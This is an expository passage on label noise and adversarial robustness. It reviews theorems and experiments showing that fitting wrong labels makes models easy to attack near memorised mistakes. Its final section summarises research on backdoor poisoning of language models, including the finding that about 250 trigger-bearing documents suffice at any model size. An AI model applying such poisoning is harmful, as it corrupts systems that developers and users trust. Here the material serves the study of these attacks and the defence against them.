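Memorised wrong labels also make a model vulnerable to an attacker who can alter inputs at test time. A model that fits a wrong label predicts wrongly at that training point, and the attacker may be able to move a nearby input to it. Adversarial error measures this risk as the share of test inputs for which the model gives a wrong answer either at the input itself or at some point within a set distance of it.

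Confining a model's errors to small regions around poisoned training points protects much less against an attacker who can perturb test inputs than it does against ordinary test error, because the attacker only needs one of these regions to be close enough to move an input into it.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that in some datasets almost every input has such a spike nearby. Suppose most of the data lies in a number of small balls of radius ρ, each containing a reasonable share of the data and only one class. If training labels flip at random and the training set is large enough, every ball will probably contain at least one mislabelled training point. A model that fits all the training labels misclassifies that point, which is at most 2ρ from every other point in the ball. The model's adversarial error at distance 2ρ is therefore at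 least as large as the share of the data in the balls.

For example, suppose 100 balls contain 90% of the data in equal shares, and 1% of the labels are wrong. With about 84,000 training examples, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the adversarial error is at least 90%. The ordinary test error can still be zero, because a model could be right everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points, which a new input would almost never match.

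Experiments show a similar gap between test error and adversarial error. Sanyal and colleagues made a dataset by adding random noise to one image each of a 0 and a 1, then flipped some of the labels. They trained a network until it fitted all 4,000 images, then searched for changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range in each pixel that would make it misclassify an image. When the images were noisy enough, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while the adversarial error rose sharply. On the full MNIST dataset, the adversarial error also rose much faster than the test error as they randomised more labels.

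In the network's internal representation, most of the altered images were close to mislabelled training images, which supports the explanation that the attack moves an input towards a memorised mistake. Far fewer of these attacks succeeded early in training, when the network had fitted the clean labels but not the wrong ones.

Adversarial training discourages this kind of memorisation but does not prevent it. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, ordinary training fitted every label, while adversarial training left 997 images unfitted. Of these, 994 had random labels. They made up only about a tenth of the randomly labelled images, so the network still memorised most of the random labels.

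The same training also tends not to fit rare but correctly labelled images, which lowers accuracy on similar test images. Jagielski and colleagues' theorem describes this difficulty. A method that treats unusual labels as likely errors will also reject some correctly labelled examples from minority subpopulations.

Wrong labels contribute to adversarial error, but Sanyal and colleagues found that removing them is not enough to make a network robust, because standard training also tends to produce decision boundaries that pass too close to the data.

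### How general the problem is

Real data may not fall into tidy balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, remove that assumption. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all the data, and let each label be wrong with probability η. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all m training labels has an adversarial error of at least 25% at distance ρ, provided that

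m ≥ (8N/η) log(2N/δ)

The number of examples the theorem requires, N, can be far too large for it to apply to real images. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for MNIST with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, but networks become vulnerable with only 50,000.

A better proof could not close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe a dataset, spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, where some model can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy labels and still have almost no adversarial error. When d is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. Fitting wrong labels is therefore not enough by itself to make a model vulnerable at realistic sample sizes. The harm seen in experiments must come partly from the structure of real data and partly from how networks fit wrong labels, which makes the resulting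 mistakes easier to reach than necessary.

Paleka and Sanyal also prove that random label flips guarantee nearly as much adversarial error as the worst choice of the same number of flips, given a slightly larger training set and slightly larger changes to the inputs. An attacker who wants to raise adversarial error therefore gains little from choosing which labels to flip. By contrast, chosen flips reduced the ordinary accuracy of decision trees far more than random ones did. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less harm than the same rate of random flips.

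Similar harm appears when a model predicts numbers. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) study how fast the worst-case squared error can fall as the number of examples n grows. The true function has d features and smoothness β, and each training label includes random noise. On unaltered inputs, the best interpolating method achieves the same rate as the best method of any kind, so fitting the noise does not slow this rate.

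This changes if an attacker can move each test input by a distance r. Ignoring constants, the best possible error for any method is then

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

For any method that fits every training label exactly, the bound has a third term, which is the expected value of the largest squared noise among the training points within distance r of the input. The attacker can move the input to whichever of these points has the noisiest label, and the model will reproduce that label. Making the spikes narrower does not help, because the bound covers every way of fitting the labels exactly.

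The third term grows with the amount of training data, an effect Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. With normally distributed noise, the largest error is typically about 1.8 standard deviations among ten training points and about 3.4 among 1,000. With more data, the attacker can reach more training points, so the damage grows even as the model's ordinary predictions improve.

A model that fits the labels only approximately can avoid most of this harm. If its predictions can differ from each training label by up to δ, only noise larger than δ contributes to the third term. The theorem concerns random noise, not deliberate poisoning, but a poisoned label far from the truth would have the same effect as an unusually large noise term.

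### Backdoors and model size

A backdoor attacker creates a new group of inputs, those that carry a trigger, and this group has no clean examples to counteract the poison. Studies of language models mostly find that extra capacity gives no protection. Gupta and colleagues cite two of them. Wan and colleagues (2023) found that larger models tend to be easier to poison while they are learning to follow instructions, and Bowen and colleagues (2024) found the same trend in three other settings, except in the Gemma-2 family. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on models poisoned from the start of their training. About 250 documents were enough to make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger phrase. The largest model needed no more poisoned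 documents than the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.
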